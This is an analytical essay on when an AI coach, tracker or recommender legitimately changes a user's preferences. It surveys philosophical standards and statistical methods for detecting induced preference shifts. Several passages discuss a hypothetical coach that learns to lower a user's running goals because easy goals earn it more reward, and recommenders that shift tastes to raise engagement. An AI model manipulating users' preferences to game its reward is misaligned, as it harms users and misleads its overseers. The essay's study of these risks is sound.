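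Ana agreed to have her steps counted and came to love walking. It would be absurd to call this a violation, so a change can be legitimate even if the person never consented to that particular effect. Consent may also not be enough to make a change legitimate. John and Shelley knew what a Fitbit does when they bought theirs, but they may have had no idea how it would affect them. Etkin's respondents were wrong even about whether a step count would make walking more enjoyable.

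Consent can be valid even when the outcome isn't the one the person expected. A patient who agrees to an operation with a one in ten chance of failure has still consented if it fails, because she was told about the risk and accepted it. A person who buys a tracker to make her walks more pleasant, without being told that it might spoil them, has not accepted that risk. Manufacturers could warn buyers that some people enjoy an activity less when they count it, and ask after a month whether they want to continue, but by then counting may have changed how they answer.

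Sax (2021), in *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*, focuses on the conduct of the company that makes the app. He builds on Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's decisions to serve the manipulator's ends. The manipulator does this by targeting her known or suspected weaknesses in a way that is not meant to be fully transparent to her. Sax argues that commercial health apps can manipulate users because their makers profit from keeping users engaged and can keep experimenting on them, but he does not claim that they always do.

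If Carol's manufacturer had lowered her count on purpose to sell her a coaching plan, this definition would explain what was wrong. But if the sensor was simply faulty, nobody manipulated her, even though she changed in the same way. The definition may also fail to cover Dan's case, because the coach's training rewarded easy goals, and perhaps nobody at the company intended this or even knew. A standard that covers only manipulation will leave out harmful changes that learning systems cause by accident.

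### Autonomy and the Fitbit that died

Owens and Cribb (2017), in *‘My Fitbit Thinks I Can Do Better!’*, discuss two notions of autonomy. On the procedural notion, which they associate mainly with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a person is autonomous if she acts on desires she endorses after critical reflection. On the substantive-relational notion, she also needs real opportunities to act on her decisions, such as enough time and money. If Dan had given up running because he worked two jobs, someone applying the second notion would look at his working hours, which no coach can change.

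Owens and Cribb argue that wearables can hinder reflection as well as support it, even when people choose to wear them. The numbers have medical authority, and some apps use pressure from friends. Some insurers also offer cheaper cover to customers who exercise, so people may exercise reluctantly to save money.

Their main illustration is an essay by the humorist David Sedaris about his Fitbit. He would return to his hotel after 12,000 steps and go out for 3,000 more. Eventually he was walking 60,000 steps a day, about 25 miles. When the Fitbit stopped working, he felt free, but then walking seemed pointless because nothing was counting his steps. He lasted five hours before ordering a replacement, which he calls "my new master".

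Sedaris noticed what the device had done to him, was relieved to lose it, and went back to it anyway. A comic essay is weak evidence about ordinary users, but Ammann's standard has to account for cases like this, because someone may notice a reason to change course and still be unable to.

### Approval by the earlier self

Frankfurt's idea of endorsement also leaves open when the person has to endorse the change. One answer is that a change is legitimate if she approves of it by the values she had beforehand. By this standard, Beth's change is legitimate and Dan's is not.

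But the earlier self may not know what she is judging. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses this problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning a person can't know what they are like without having them. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, repeats Paul's example of durian, a fruit that people tend to love or despise. No description can tell a newcomer what it will taste like to her. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences. Becoming a parent can be both. Paul argues that people can't rationally choose such an experience by comparing what their lives would be like with and without it, because they don't know what it will be like and it will change how they value things.

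The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out several replies to Paul. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe the experience. It seems reasonable to look. Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's reports is not basing her choice on what the experience will be like for her. She also thinks that an authentic choice requires people to assign the values themselves.

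This answer is more persuasive for parenthood than for trackers. Ana had walked before, so tracking her walks was less unfamiliar than tasting durian for the first time. To predict how a year of counting would affect her walks, she could probably rely more on good data about people like her than on her imagination.

The earlier self is also biased, because she judges the change by values she might lose. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that it will cause him to lose his ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if that happens. The older man might think he had simply grown up. If earlier selves always had the final say, people who started with cruel or petty values could block their own improvement.

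### Approval by the later self

Someone's later approval of a change is weak evidence that the change was good if it altered the values by which she judges it, because her approval is then partly a product of the change. A test that counts a change as legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards would pass Ana, but also Elsa, who now loves jazz and may well be grateful to the cult. It would also pass John and Shelley for as long as they care about the count, and Dan, who has no complaint about his short runs.

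In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) nevertheless gives the later self a special authority. She argues that people can't acquire a value by endorsing it, because they can endorse only what they already value. Someone may conclude that she ought to care about political activism and still not care about it. Working on one's inclinations doesn't create new values either. A person who values health and joins a gym to develop a liking for exercise is acting on a value she already has.

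Callard adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, she has not created anything new. If it doesn't, it seems to be something that happened to her. Callard's solution is aspiration, in which someone works towards a value she only partly grasps. The self she is trying to become sets the standard for whether her efforts succeed. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) gives the example of someone learning to appreciate classical music, who knows her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it.

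Callard aims to explain how people can create themselves, but her account also suggests a test of legitimacy. The later self's approval would count if the earlier self had been trying to learn the value. Daniel passes this test, but Finley doesn't. Beth is almost exactly like Callard's gym-goer, so she has gained a useful inclination but no new value. Ana was not aspiring at first, though she may have started to after a few good walks made her suspect there was more to discover. Dan fails because he was trying to become a runner.

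Unlike Ammann's standard, this test requires a judgement about which things have value. *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, the next chapter of Callard's book, explains that aspiration is a kind of learning, and nobody can learn to appreciate a value that isn't there. Her example of a pursuit that leads to no real value is becoming a gangster. Deciding whether John and Shelley could have been aspiring would therefore require deciding whether a high step count is worth caring about for its own sake. Asking the couple would not settle this, because their current values are in question.

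### Weighing the earlier and later selves

Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether someone who foresees that her preferences will change should choose by her present preferences alone or partly defer to her future ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew would give weight to past, present and future selves and choose the option with the highest weighted total.

Suppose that Dan, before he starts coaching, rates a year of hard goals at 10 and a year of easy goals at 2. Afterwards he would rate the hard year at 5, because he missed so many goals, and the easy year at 9. If the earlier self has weight w and the later self has weight 1 − w, the hard year scores 10w + 5(1 − w) and the easy year scores 2w + 9(1 − w). The hard year scores higher if w is more than a third.

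So the result depends on the weights, and reasonable people could disagree about them. Paul also objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that it assumes different selves' ratings are comparable.

A coach that chooses the goals creates another problem, because the coach can also influence the later ratings. Suppose it makes Dan so easy to please that he would rate the easy year at 20. The hard year then scores higher only if the earlier self's weight is above about 0.65. Giving the earlier self some weight reduces the coach's incentive to change Dan but doesn't remove it.

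### Approval with full information

A change might also be legitimate if the person would approve of it once she knew the relevant facts, including how it came about. This standard rightly rules out Carol's change, because she would never have given up hill walking if she had known that her tracker was faulty.

Whether Dan would accept the change depends on when he learns the facts. If he had learned at the start that the coach would lower his goals because easy goals earned it more reward, he would have refused. If he learns it now, he may accept it and go for his short run. Full information corrects his factual mistakes but doesn't settle whether his old or his new values should count.

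Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes an Anchoring Problem for personalised AI advisors. An advisor that holds to the values a user started with may ignore real growth, but one that follows whatever she says now may encourage her to make excuses. Lang imagines an advisor that has one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives advice that brings the two closer together.

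Suppose a lapsed vegetarian tells this advisor that she no longer cares about avoiding meat. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still hold them and be excusing a lapse. Lang thinks the advisor should work out with her which is true. It should not veto her decision, but it should ask for more justification if the change is abrupt, important and poorly explained.

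This could help Beth on a wet evening when she insists that she never cared about exercise. It would help Dan less, because his ambitions shrank slightly each week and no single step would need much justification. Ana, meanwhile, might have to defend a sudden love of walking that she could hardly put into words. The advisor would also be asking Dan about a change it had caused. It would need a record of his original goals, and its developers would have to make sure it gained nothing from persuading him to drop them.

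### Elster on sour grapes

People can also stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive if an unconscious process adjusts what someone wants to what she can get, which spares her frustration. He distinguishes this from learning by experience and from character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires. If the lost option becomes available again, an adaptive preference tends to reverse, whereas one that came from experience tends to last.

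By this standard, Ana learned and Beth planned her own character. Carol resembles Elster's fox, except that the hills were within her reach. She believed they were beyond her, so she came to like them less. Dan fits less well, because the half marathon was never out of reach. The coach stopped suggesting anything that would prepare him for it. To cover his case, Elster's idea would have to include preferences that adapt to what a system keeps offering, as well as to what is possible.

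Elster's critics point out that adapting can be healthy. Martha Nussbaum notes that children who want to fly like birds eventually drop the wish, and are probably better off for it. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people can have good reason to act on an adaptive preference if they would endorse it on reflection. If a runner injures her knee and gradually comes to love swimming without planning to, her new preference does not seem to need correcting.

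The philosopher Serene Khader relies on an account of flourishing instead. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she treats a preference as worrying, roughly, if it conflicts with someone's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that do not support flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. Dan has little to worry about by this standard, since people can flourish without running half marathons. A preference would be much more clearly worrying if a coach had taught someone in chronic pain to stop hoping for relief. Khader's approach explains why some adaptations matter more than others, but unlike Elster's, it needs an account of what flourishing involves.

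### Kanwal and Tran's five conditions

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas into five conditions, which they call meta-preferences. Three are their limits on influence, regret and factual error, and the other two concern conflict within a person and keeping her options open. In the table, θₜ stands for her preferences at time t, and sₜ for her circumstances and beliefs.

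| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The total conflict between her layers of preference, Σ γᵗD(θₜ, sₜ), stays within a limit. D measures the conflict at time t, and γ can give later conflict less weight |
| Reflective endorsement | Judging by her preferences at the end, she is not too dissatisfied with what happened |
| Bounded influence | The distance Δₜ between her expected preferences with the system and under a baseline stays within a limit δ at every step, and the sum of these distances stays within a budget B |
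| Epistemic integrity | The system is not expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it favours keeping her options open |

The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring conflict between layers by comparing how likely each would make her to choose each action. One such measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 when the probabilities are identical to 1 when the layers would never lead her to the same action.

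Suppose Beth would go out walking on 20% of evenings if she followed her short-term wants and on 90% if she followed her values. The divergence between the two is about 0.40. After six months with the tracker, following her wants would take her out on 70% of evenings, and the divergence falls to 0.05. Suppose Dan starts with the same percentages for running, but his coach leaves his wants at 20% and lowers his values to 30%. His divergence falls further, to 0.01.

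So a system can make someone more coherent by helping her live up to her values or by lowering them. Kanwal and Tran seem to mean the first, since in their example a person revises a practical goal to serve a deeper commitment, but the formula does not distinguish between the two.

The limits on influence could protect Dan, but they would also restrict Ana. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how quickly preferences change, but as written it limits how far they can ever get from the baseline. If Ana's love of walking is scored from 0 to 1, the baseline stays at 0 and δ is 0.2, she can never get past 0.2, even over ten years. Any lasting change also eventually uses up the budget. A constant difference of 0.1 from the baseline, counted daily, uses up a budget of 30 in 300 days. A limit on the change from one day to the next would be closer to what they intend, though a coach could then move Dan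 a long way in small steps.

Empowerment under uncertainty addresses part of this problem. A coach that wasn't sure whether Dan had given up on racing would help him stay fit enough to change his mind. But if it took every goal he met as proof that he wanted easy goals, it would become confident that he had given up on racing and stop keeping that option open.

Kanwal and Tran say their conditions are not the only correct ones, and they leave the layers, limits and baseline for others to specify. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. In such cases, protecting the person's agency may require changing what they want. Kanwal and Tran think requirements should become stricter as a system gains influence, so a step counter would need less scrutiny than a coach that talks to its user every day.

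### Where the standards agree, and legitimacy by degrees

The table applies the main standards to the five cases. "Yes" means that the change is legitimate by that standard.

| Case | Control over the process | Earlier self | Later self | Informed self | Elster | Kanwal and Tran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Mostly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with loose limits on influence |
| John and Shelley | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
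| Beth | Yes at the start, less so later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, depending on the baseline |
| Carol | No | No | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Dan | Doubtful | No | Yes | Depends on when he is told | Unclear | Only with loose limits on influence |

The standards agree most about Beth and Carol. Beth knew what she was doing and wanted the result. Carol changed because of a factual error, and only her later contentment could count in favour of the change. Ana does well too, and any doubtful result for her seems to come from a weakness in the standard. Her earlier self could not foresee what she would enjoy, and a tight limit on influence blocks good changes along with bad ones.

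The standards give different results for Dan, John and Shelley because all three are content with what they have become. Their contentment deserves some weight, since they are the ones living these lives. Dan's deserves less, because the coach produced it and earned reward for doing so. John and Shelley could at least see what their trackers were counting. Nguyen's tailoring argument gives a reason to think that the count fits their lives badly, but this concerns how well their lives are going and does not show that anyone wronged them.

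These differences are easier to describe if legitimacy comes in degrees. People can know more or less about what is influencing them, have more or less say in where it leads, and find it easier or harder to stop. Some changes can be compared without weighing these factors against each other. Ana's change is more legitimate than Carol's because Ana had accurate information and was at least as free in other respects. Ana's and Beth's changes are harder to rank, since Beth planned hers and Ana could more easily have abandoned hers, but both should be left alone regardless of which is more legitimate.

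Degrees of legitimacy also allow for different responses. Carol's manufacturer should correct her count and tell her about the fault. Dan's coach should explain why his goals shrank and offer him the old ones again, without insisting that he take them. For John and Shelley, it may be enough for a friend to ask whether they are enjoying their holiday.

The main objection to treating legitimacy as a matter of degree is that developers need a yes or no when deciding whether to release a system. They can set minimum requirements, such as accurate information and an easy way to stop, and still judge legitimacy by degree above that minimum. Training a coach to raise a single overall legitimacy score would be riskier. If the score relied on users' ratings of how free they felt, the coach could earn reward by making them feel free, whether or not they could easily stop.

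## How a change of preference could be detected

In the examples of Ana, Beth, Carol and Dan, the change of preference was assumed. With real people, someone would first have to find out whether a preference had changed, and a record of behaviour can be misleading.

The earlier model of Mara's walking reduces to two unknowns, a (her liking for walking) and b (the extra motivation she gets from seeing her step count). She chooses s thousand steps a day to maximise (a + b)s − s²/2, so she walks s = a + b when she can see the count and s = a when she can't. Before she bought the tracker, a was 7. A year later, a has fallen to 6 and b is 3, so she walks 9,000 steps. An agent that treats the total as a measure of liking would wrongly conclude that her liking had risen from 7 to 9.

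If the count is always visible, the agent can learn only that a + b = 9, which would also be true if a were 9 and b were 0. A period without the count gives the agent the second equation it needs, because Mara then walks 6,000 steps.

Mara's steps also vary from day to day. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 2,500, an agent needs about 11 counted and 11 uncounted days for an 80% chance of detecting the 3,000-step effect of counting. It needs about 98 uncounted days before a change and 98 after it for the same chance of detecting that her average on uncounted days has fallen from 7,000 to 6,000. An agent can therefore show that a display affects Mara with far fewer days of data than it needs to show that her liking for walking has changed.

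### Hiding the count

Researchers can estimate a by recording someone's steps without showing her the count, and b by comparing that record with a period when she can see it. *Expected values for pedometer-determined physical activity in older populations* describes a study in which older adults walked 400 more steps a day with an open pedometer than with a sealed one. That difference is a rough estimate of b. The open pedometer came first, so some of the extra steps may reflect the novelty of the device.

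A hidden count is a good baseline only if people do not react to the device itself. Häusser, Janurek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep*. They gave students a red motion sensor for one week and a black one for another, in random order, and told them that the red one measured activity and the black one measured sleep. The sensors were identical except for colour, and each recorded both activity and sleep. In the first of two studies, the 94 students analysed showed no sign of walking more when they thought the sensor was measuring their activity. The second study, with sensors worn on the hip, had the same result.

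An earlier meta-analysis estimated the effect of being measured at 0.27 standard deviations, but Häusser and colleagues point out that 13 of its 18 confidence intervals included zero and that two pedometer studies were largely responsible for the average. Their own participants wore a sensor in both weeks, so the comparison would not have shown an effect of wearing a device.

Hammad, Alnawayseh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawthorne Effect in Screening Ambulatory Activity Status Using Wearable Pedometers*, report a very different result. They gave 30 men a sham step-counting watch, told them it would record their steps, and compared the week's steps on their iPhones with earlier records from the same phones. Steps rose by 63% in young men, 56% in middle-aged men and 82% in older men. Those percentages imply more than 3,000 extra steps a day, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own model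 estimate of 478. Each age group had only ten men with a watch. Phones also count steps only when carried, and men who believed their steps were being recorded may have carried their phones more. The sensor study's careful design makes it better evidence, at least about young adults.

Hidden counts raise an ethical problem because researchers have to conceal them from participants. Häusser and colleagues obtained consent but misled people about what each sensor measured. Researchers can avoid this by asking permission to use existing records, such as the steps Mara's phone logged before she looked at them. *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity* used a similar approach with people who already owned activity monitors. Their old records show how they behaved before the study, but not how they behaved before they could see a count.

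### Taking the count away

In a withdrawal test, researchers remove the feedback and observe what people do next. If Mara goes back to 7,000 steps, the extra 2,000 probably depended on the display. If she drops to 6,000, she probably likes walking less than before, and if she stays at 9,000, some effect of her year with the tracker has lasted.

The test has to last long enough for habits to fade. If her year of walking home has left a habit worth 2,000 steps a day, and that habit halves every four weeks without the count, she would walk 8,000 steps a day when the count disappears, 7,000 after four weeks and 6,500 after eight. After a one-week test, researchers would wrongly conclude that she likes walking more than before. A short test could also produce the opposite error, because someone who has just lost her count may feel for a few days that walking is pointless. Etkin's follow-up without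 a page count lasted two minutes, which is far too short to rule out either error.

*The Influence of the Local Neighbourhood Environment on Walking Levels* reports a walking programme with a much longer follow-up. Over three months, people in the full programme gained 3,175 steps a day, compared with 154 for people on a waiting list. Twelve months after the programme, participants still averaged 1,509 more steps a day than at the start. They wore sealed pedometers during the measured weeks, so seeing their step counts at the time can't explain the gain. They may have come to like walking more, but habit or a belief that walking was good for them could also explain it. The twelve-month comparison found no difference between a full and a minimal version of the programme, and it can't show what people would have done without either. Only 45 of the 76 people measured at the start were still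 taking part, and those who had stopped walking may have been more likely to leave.

A better trial would randomly assign the date when each person loses their step count, so that researchers could compare people who had just lost it with people who still had it in the same weather. The main ethical problem is that the trial takes away something that may be helping. This matters little for an office worker who walks home, but more for a patient whose recovery depends on regular exercise.

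### False feedback and true corrections

False feedback, as in the trial by Zahrt and colleagues, can help separate beliefs from preferences. Researchers randomly choose who sees a false number, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the false number.

It is less clear how the number causes these effects. A low step count may convince someone that she is unfit, but it also leaves her further from 10,000 steps. If she walks more after seeing it, she may be worried about her health or simply want a higher number. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling her the truth about her fitness without changing the display. This should ease the worry but not the wish for a higher number.

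False feedback is the most ethically troubling of these designs, because it misleads people about their health and can make them feel worse. Telling them the truth afterwards does not undo the weeks they spent misled. Researchers could instead give a random half of participants true information that most people lack, such as how their activity compares with that of others their age. Such a trial can measure the effect of a belief without deceiving anyone, but only for beliefs that are wrong or incomplete to begin with.

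### Choosing between counted and uncounted walks

A researcher could also ask Mara to choose between a walk that adds to her count and one that doesn't. If the two walks are otherwise the same, she gives up nothing by choosing the counted one, so the researcher learns little. The choice is more informative when the uncounted walk is better in some other way. For example, she could choose between half an hour on the ring road with her tracker and half an hour by the canal without it. If she picks the ring road, the researcher can add a friend's company to the canal walk, and keep improving it until she switches, to find out how much she will give up to add to her count.

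She may prefer counted walks because she wants a complete record for information, or because there is a prize for a high total, rather than because the number has become a goal in itself. To test whether she wants the record, the researcher could offer to record the canal walk and send her the figures a month later. That would satisfy someone who wants good records, but not someone who wants to see 9,000 tonight. Removing the prize would test whether it explains her preference.

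This design involves no deception, and participants lose at most a few pleasant walks. But it measures what people want, which may differ from what they enjoy.

### Measuring enjoyment and well-being separately

In the model, the same behaviour could mean that the tracker made Mara better or worse off. Before she had it, her walking was worth 7 × 7 − 7²/2 = 24.5. If the pull of the count is a real benefit to her, her walking is now worth 9 × 9 − 9²/2 = 40.5. If the pull gets her moving but gives her nothing, her walking is worth 6 × 9 − 9²/2 = 13.5, because she is walking further than she enjoys. Her steps are the same in both cases, so someone has to ask her whether the pull benefits her.

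Enjoyment of an activity and general well-being need separate questions. In Etkin's third experiment, the two were only weakly correlated (0.28), and a statistical analysis sorted the questions into two groups. Mara could therefore enjoy her walks less and still be happier overall, perhaps because she sleeps better. Etkin also checked whether people enjoyed walking less because they had walked more. In the second experiment, steps and enjoyment were almost uncorrelated (−0.10), so fatigue is unlikely to explain the lower enjoyment, provided the pedometers worked.

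Ratings can also change when enjoyment does not. For example, someone who has discovered a wonderful route may rate her ordinary walks lower. Asking about a particular walk soon after it ends should reduce this problem but will not remove it. The ethical drawbacks are small, although frequent questions are a nuisance and can affect behaviour.

### How many people a test needs

Etkin's second experiment gives a sense of the numbers. The difference in enjoyment between open and sealed pedometers was about 0.47 standard deviations, which is the effect size d. For an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

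2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² = 73 people.

Etkin's study had groups of 50 and 41 people, which gave it roughly a 60% chance of detecting the effect. The true effect may well be smaller than the one reported, so it would be prudent to plan for one half as large, which requires about 290 people per group.

Testing each person in both conditions would require fewer participants than comparing separate groups. If enjoyment ratings in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, 37 people would be enough to detect the original effect. But this design assumes that people can go back to how they were, and the test is meant to find out whether the count has changed them.

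Distinguishing the four readings of Mara's rise from 7,000 to 9,000 steps also requires several tests. The table gives the simplest prediction for each, assuming only one thing has changed.

| Reading | If the count disappears for several months | If she learns the true facts about her activity | Her rating of her walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Near 9,000 while she can still judge the distance | 9,000 | Unchanged |
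| Greater liking | 9,000 | 9,000 | Higher |
| Wanting the number | 7,000 | 9,000 | Unchanged |
| A false belief that she is inactive | 9,000 while she believes it | 7,000 | Unchanged |

Hiding the count can identify only one of the four. A trial could hide the count from half of its participants and, independently, correct the facts for half. If both effects were the size of Etkin's (0.47 standard deviations), about 146 people in total would be enough to estimate them. The trial would need about 580 people to find out whether the effect of one intervention depends on the other, if that effect differed by 0.47 standard deviations with and without the other intervention.

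### Estimating what would have happened without the agent

Companies that run learning systems have far more data than this, but rarely a hidden count or an enjoyment rating. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating from ordinary records how a recommender changes its users. Their method describes each item by a list of numbers x and the user's preferences by another list u, so that the item is worth u·x to her. It has three steps:

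1. Assume a rule that connects preferences to choices. In their experiments, the probability of choosing an item rises in proportion to exp(β u·x), where a higher β means that the user chooses more consistently.
2. Train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network has to predict each choice by first estimating u, so it also learns how u tends to change.
3. Simulate a different recommender. The network predicts a choice from the items that recommender would show, adds the choice to the user's history, and repeats.

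The no-agent baseline was a simulated recommender that showed items at random. Ideally, the baseline would be how preferences develop in someone who can see all the content and has full control over what she looks at. Nobody has data on such people, but choosing items at random at least removes the recommender's influence over the selection.

They then measured how far a recommender had moved someone by adding up, over time,

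E[x·u(recommender) − x·u(baseline)].

This total measures how much more she values what she consumed than she would have with her baseline preferences. It is large if a recommender has led her to love things she would otherwise have been indifferent to.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender that planned ahead achieved a total engagement of 7.49. By the users' baseline preferences, the same items were worth −1.09, so the true distance was 8.58. The network estimated these values as 5.58 and 2.05, a distance of 3.53, so it missed more than half of the change. It correctly ranked this recommender below one penalised for shifting preferences. On this evidence, a company could use such a method to find out which of two designs changes people more, but not to certify that either stays within a safe limit.

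The assumed choice rule is the main weakness. If two items differ in value by 1 and β, which measures how consistently the user chooses, is 1, she picks the better item 73% of the time. If that later rises to 88%, either the difference in value or β may have doubled, and her choices would be the same in both cases. If the rule omits an influence on her choices, such as a visible count, the network will also treat its effect as a preference.

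Random recommendations can also change people. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, a 2022 paper, simulates the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. If each item shown moves a person's tastes a tenth of the way towards it, only 35% of the original taste remains after ten random items. A baseline of random content would then describe someone whose tastes had drifted towards the average of the catalogue. The equivalent baseline for Mara, a coach that sends random messages, could also change her, so it would not show what she would prefer with no coach.

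Later work has not settled how to model such changes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between borrowing a model from psychology or the study of opinions and learning one from data. Borrowed models may be wrong about a particular group of users, and learned models may not separate the recommender's influence from other influences. The paper notes that one learned model deals mainly with changes from external causes.

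### Leaving some users out at random

A randomised holdout is a more direct way to estimate the baseline. The company randomly picks some users, leaves them without the agent for months, and compares them with the rest. Unlike the randomised prompts in HeartSteps, a holdout compares different people, so it can detect a lasting change in how much users like walking.

Both groups should be in the same situation at the final measurement. If the coach is still prompting one group, a difference in steps may be due to those prompts. After two weeks in which nobody has a coach or a visible step count, a difference is more likely to reflect a change that has lasted.

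*Constructive Alignment* cites the closest large example, an experiment in which randomly chosen people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The experiment measured the effect of losing everything on Facebook, including friends' posts and advertisements, so it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the algorithm that ranks them. The participants were also existing Facebook users, so the experiment was closer to a withdrawal test than to a comparison with people Facebook had never influenced.

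A holdout that compares averages can easily miss a system that changes only a few vulnerable users, as the system in Williams and colleagues' experiments did. If a coach shifted the preferences of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the others, detecting the change in the average would take about 39,000 people in each group. A large company has enough users for this, but an academic trial almost never does. The company would need fewer people if it suspected in advance which users were vulnerable and compared only those.

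People in a holdout group go without the service, which may leave them worse or better off. Companies can keep behaviour natural by running holdouts without users' knowledge, but they could instead ask for general consent when someone signs up and explain the results afterwards.

### Measuring the distance between preferences

Once an agent has estimates of someone's preferences at two times, or with and without its influence, it needs a measure of how much the estimates differ. Kanwal and Tran suggest several in *Constructive Alignment*, and the choice depends on how the agent represents preferences. For a list of numbers, it can use ordinary geometric distance. For a ranking, it can use Kendall's tau, which reflects how many pairs have swapped order. For probabilities, it can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Wasserstein distance.

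These measures can differ on how large a change is. If Mara goes from always walking exactly 7,000 steps to always walking 7,500, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1, its maximum, because the two patterns don't overlap. It would also be 1 if she went from 7,000 to 12,000. The Wasserstein distance reflects how far the probability has to move, so it is 500 in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Unordered options such as walking, swimming and yoga may have no natural distance between them, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence makes more sense there.

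Recommender researchers often apply such measures directly to what people consume. *MEMOIR* (2026) calculates the divergence between the categories of items a user engages with in one period and those in the next, and concludes that changing preferences are "a dominant behavioral pattern". *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) uses a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and gives the example of a reader whose interest in children's books fell sharply. The reader may have lost interest in them, or a child may have grown up. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing what people would do in a fixed situation, which removes some of these differences in circumstances.

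Chance alone also produces some divergence. If Mara is always equally likely to walk or swim and exercises twice a week, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between one week and the next is about 0.28. With 20 sessions in each period, it falls to about 0.02. People who leave few records will therefore seem more changeable than they are.

*Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) studies how a recommender's list changes when the request mentions something about the user's identity. Because any change of wording can alter the list, the researchers also reworded each request in three ways that kept its meaning, and counted only the change beyond what rewording produced. The "drift" here is in the recommender's output, not in anyone's preferences, but the same correction would work for people. An agent could measure the difference between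 two halves of the same month, when Mara's preferences have probably stayed the same, and treat a difference between months as a possible change only if it is larger.

### Telling a change from noise

The best evidence about how much people's judgements vary without any agent's influence comes from *Moral Change or Noise?*, which asked people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the details and the positions of the patients shuffled. The researchers analysed 404 people who completed between three and five sessions over up to two weeks.

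On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient. Someone who answered the same comparison six times by tossing a coin would depart from their more frequent answer about 34% of the time, rather than 50%, because one answer usually comes up more often by luck. On the hardest comparisons, people therefore departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by guessing.

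Inconsistency on this scale can easily look like change. If someone has a fixed 20% chance of departing from her usual answer, any two of her answers will differ 32% of the time. An agent that updated its view of her whenever her answer differed would often be reacting to random variation. The repeats within each session can be used to test for real change. If her answers from different weeks disagree no more often than her answers from the same afternoon, they give no sign that her preferences have changed between weeks.

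The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models across sessions. Agreement was lower for sessions further apart, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time. Random noise should be the same whatever the gap, so this suggests that some people's preferences changed. However, time accounts for only about 1% of the variation in agreement.

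It is harder to tell which people changed. The researchers classed 153 of the 404 people as unstable in both their answers and their fitted models, but many of the 153 may only have been inconsistent. Someone who answers partly at random will produce a different fitted model each time even if her preferences never change, and the two kinds of stability were strongly correlated (0.65). AI models trained on these 153 people's own answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the steadiest group's answers.

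Even a real change in people's answers had more than one possible explanation. The 196 people with the steadier answers tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired and stopped reading carefully, in which case it should prefer the earlier ones. The researchers conclude that choices alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases and that people also need to explain their reasons.

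### When asking changes the answer

Asking for reasons helps only if the questions don't create what they are meant to find. For example, people who answer questions about an activity sometimes do more of it, which psychologists call the question–behaviour effect. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites an experiment in which students who had answered questions about their intentions to exercise reported 12% more exercise two months later.

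Asking people about a behaviour seems to change it less than early studies suggested. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people and found an average effect of 0.06. In the six trials whose plans were registered in advance, the average was −0.02, which suggests that many earlier researchers published mainly their successes.

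Physical activity may be an exception. Miles and colleagues included five trials of it, which had an average effect of 0.21, nearly half of Etkin's effect on enjoyment. But all five came from an older set of studies, almost none of which had registered a plan, so the true effect could well be smaller.

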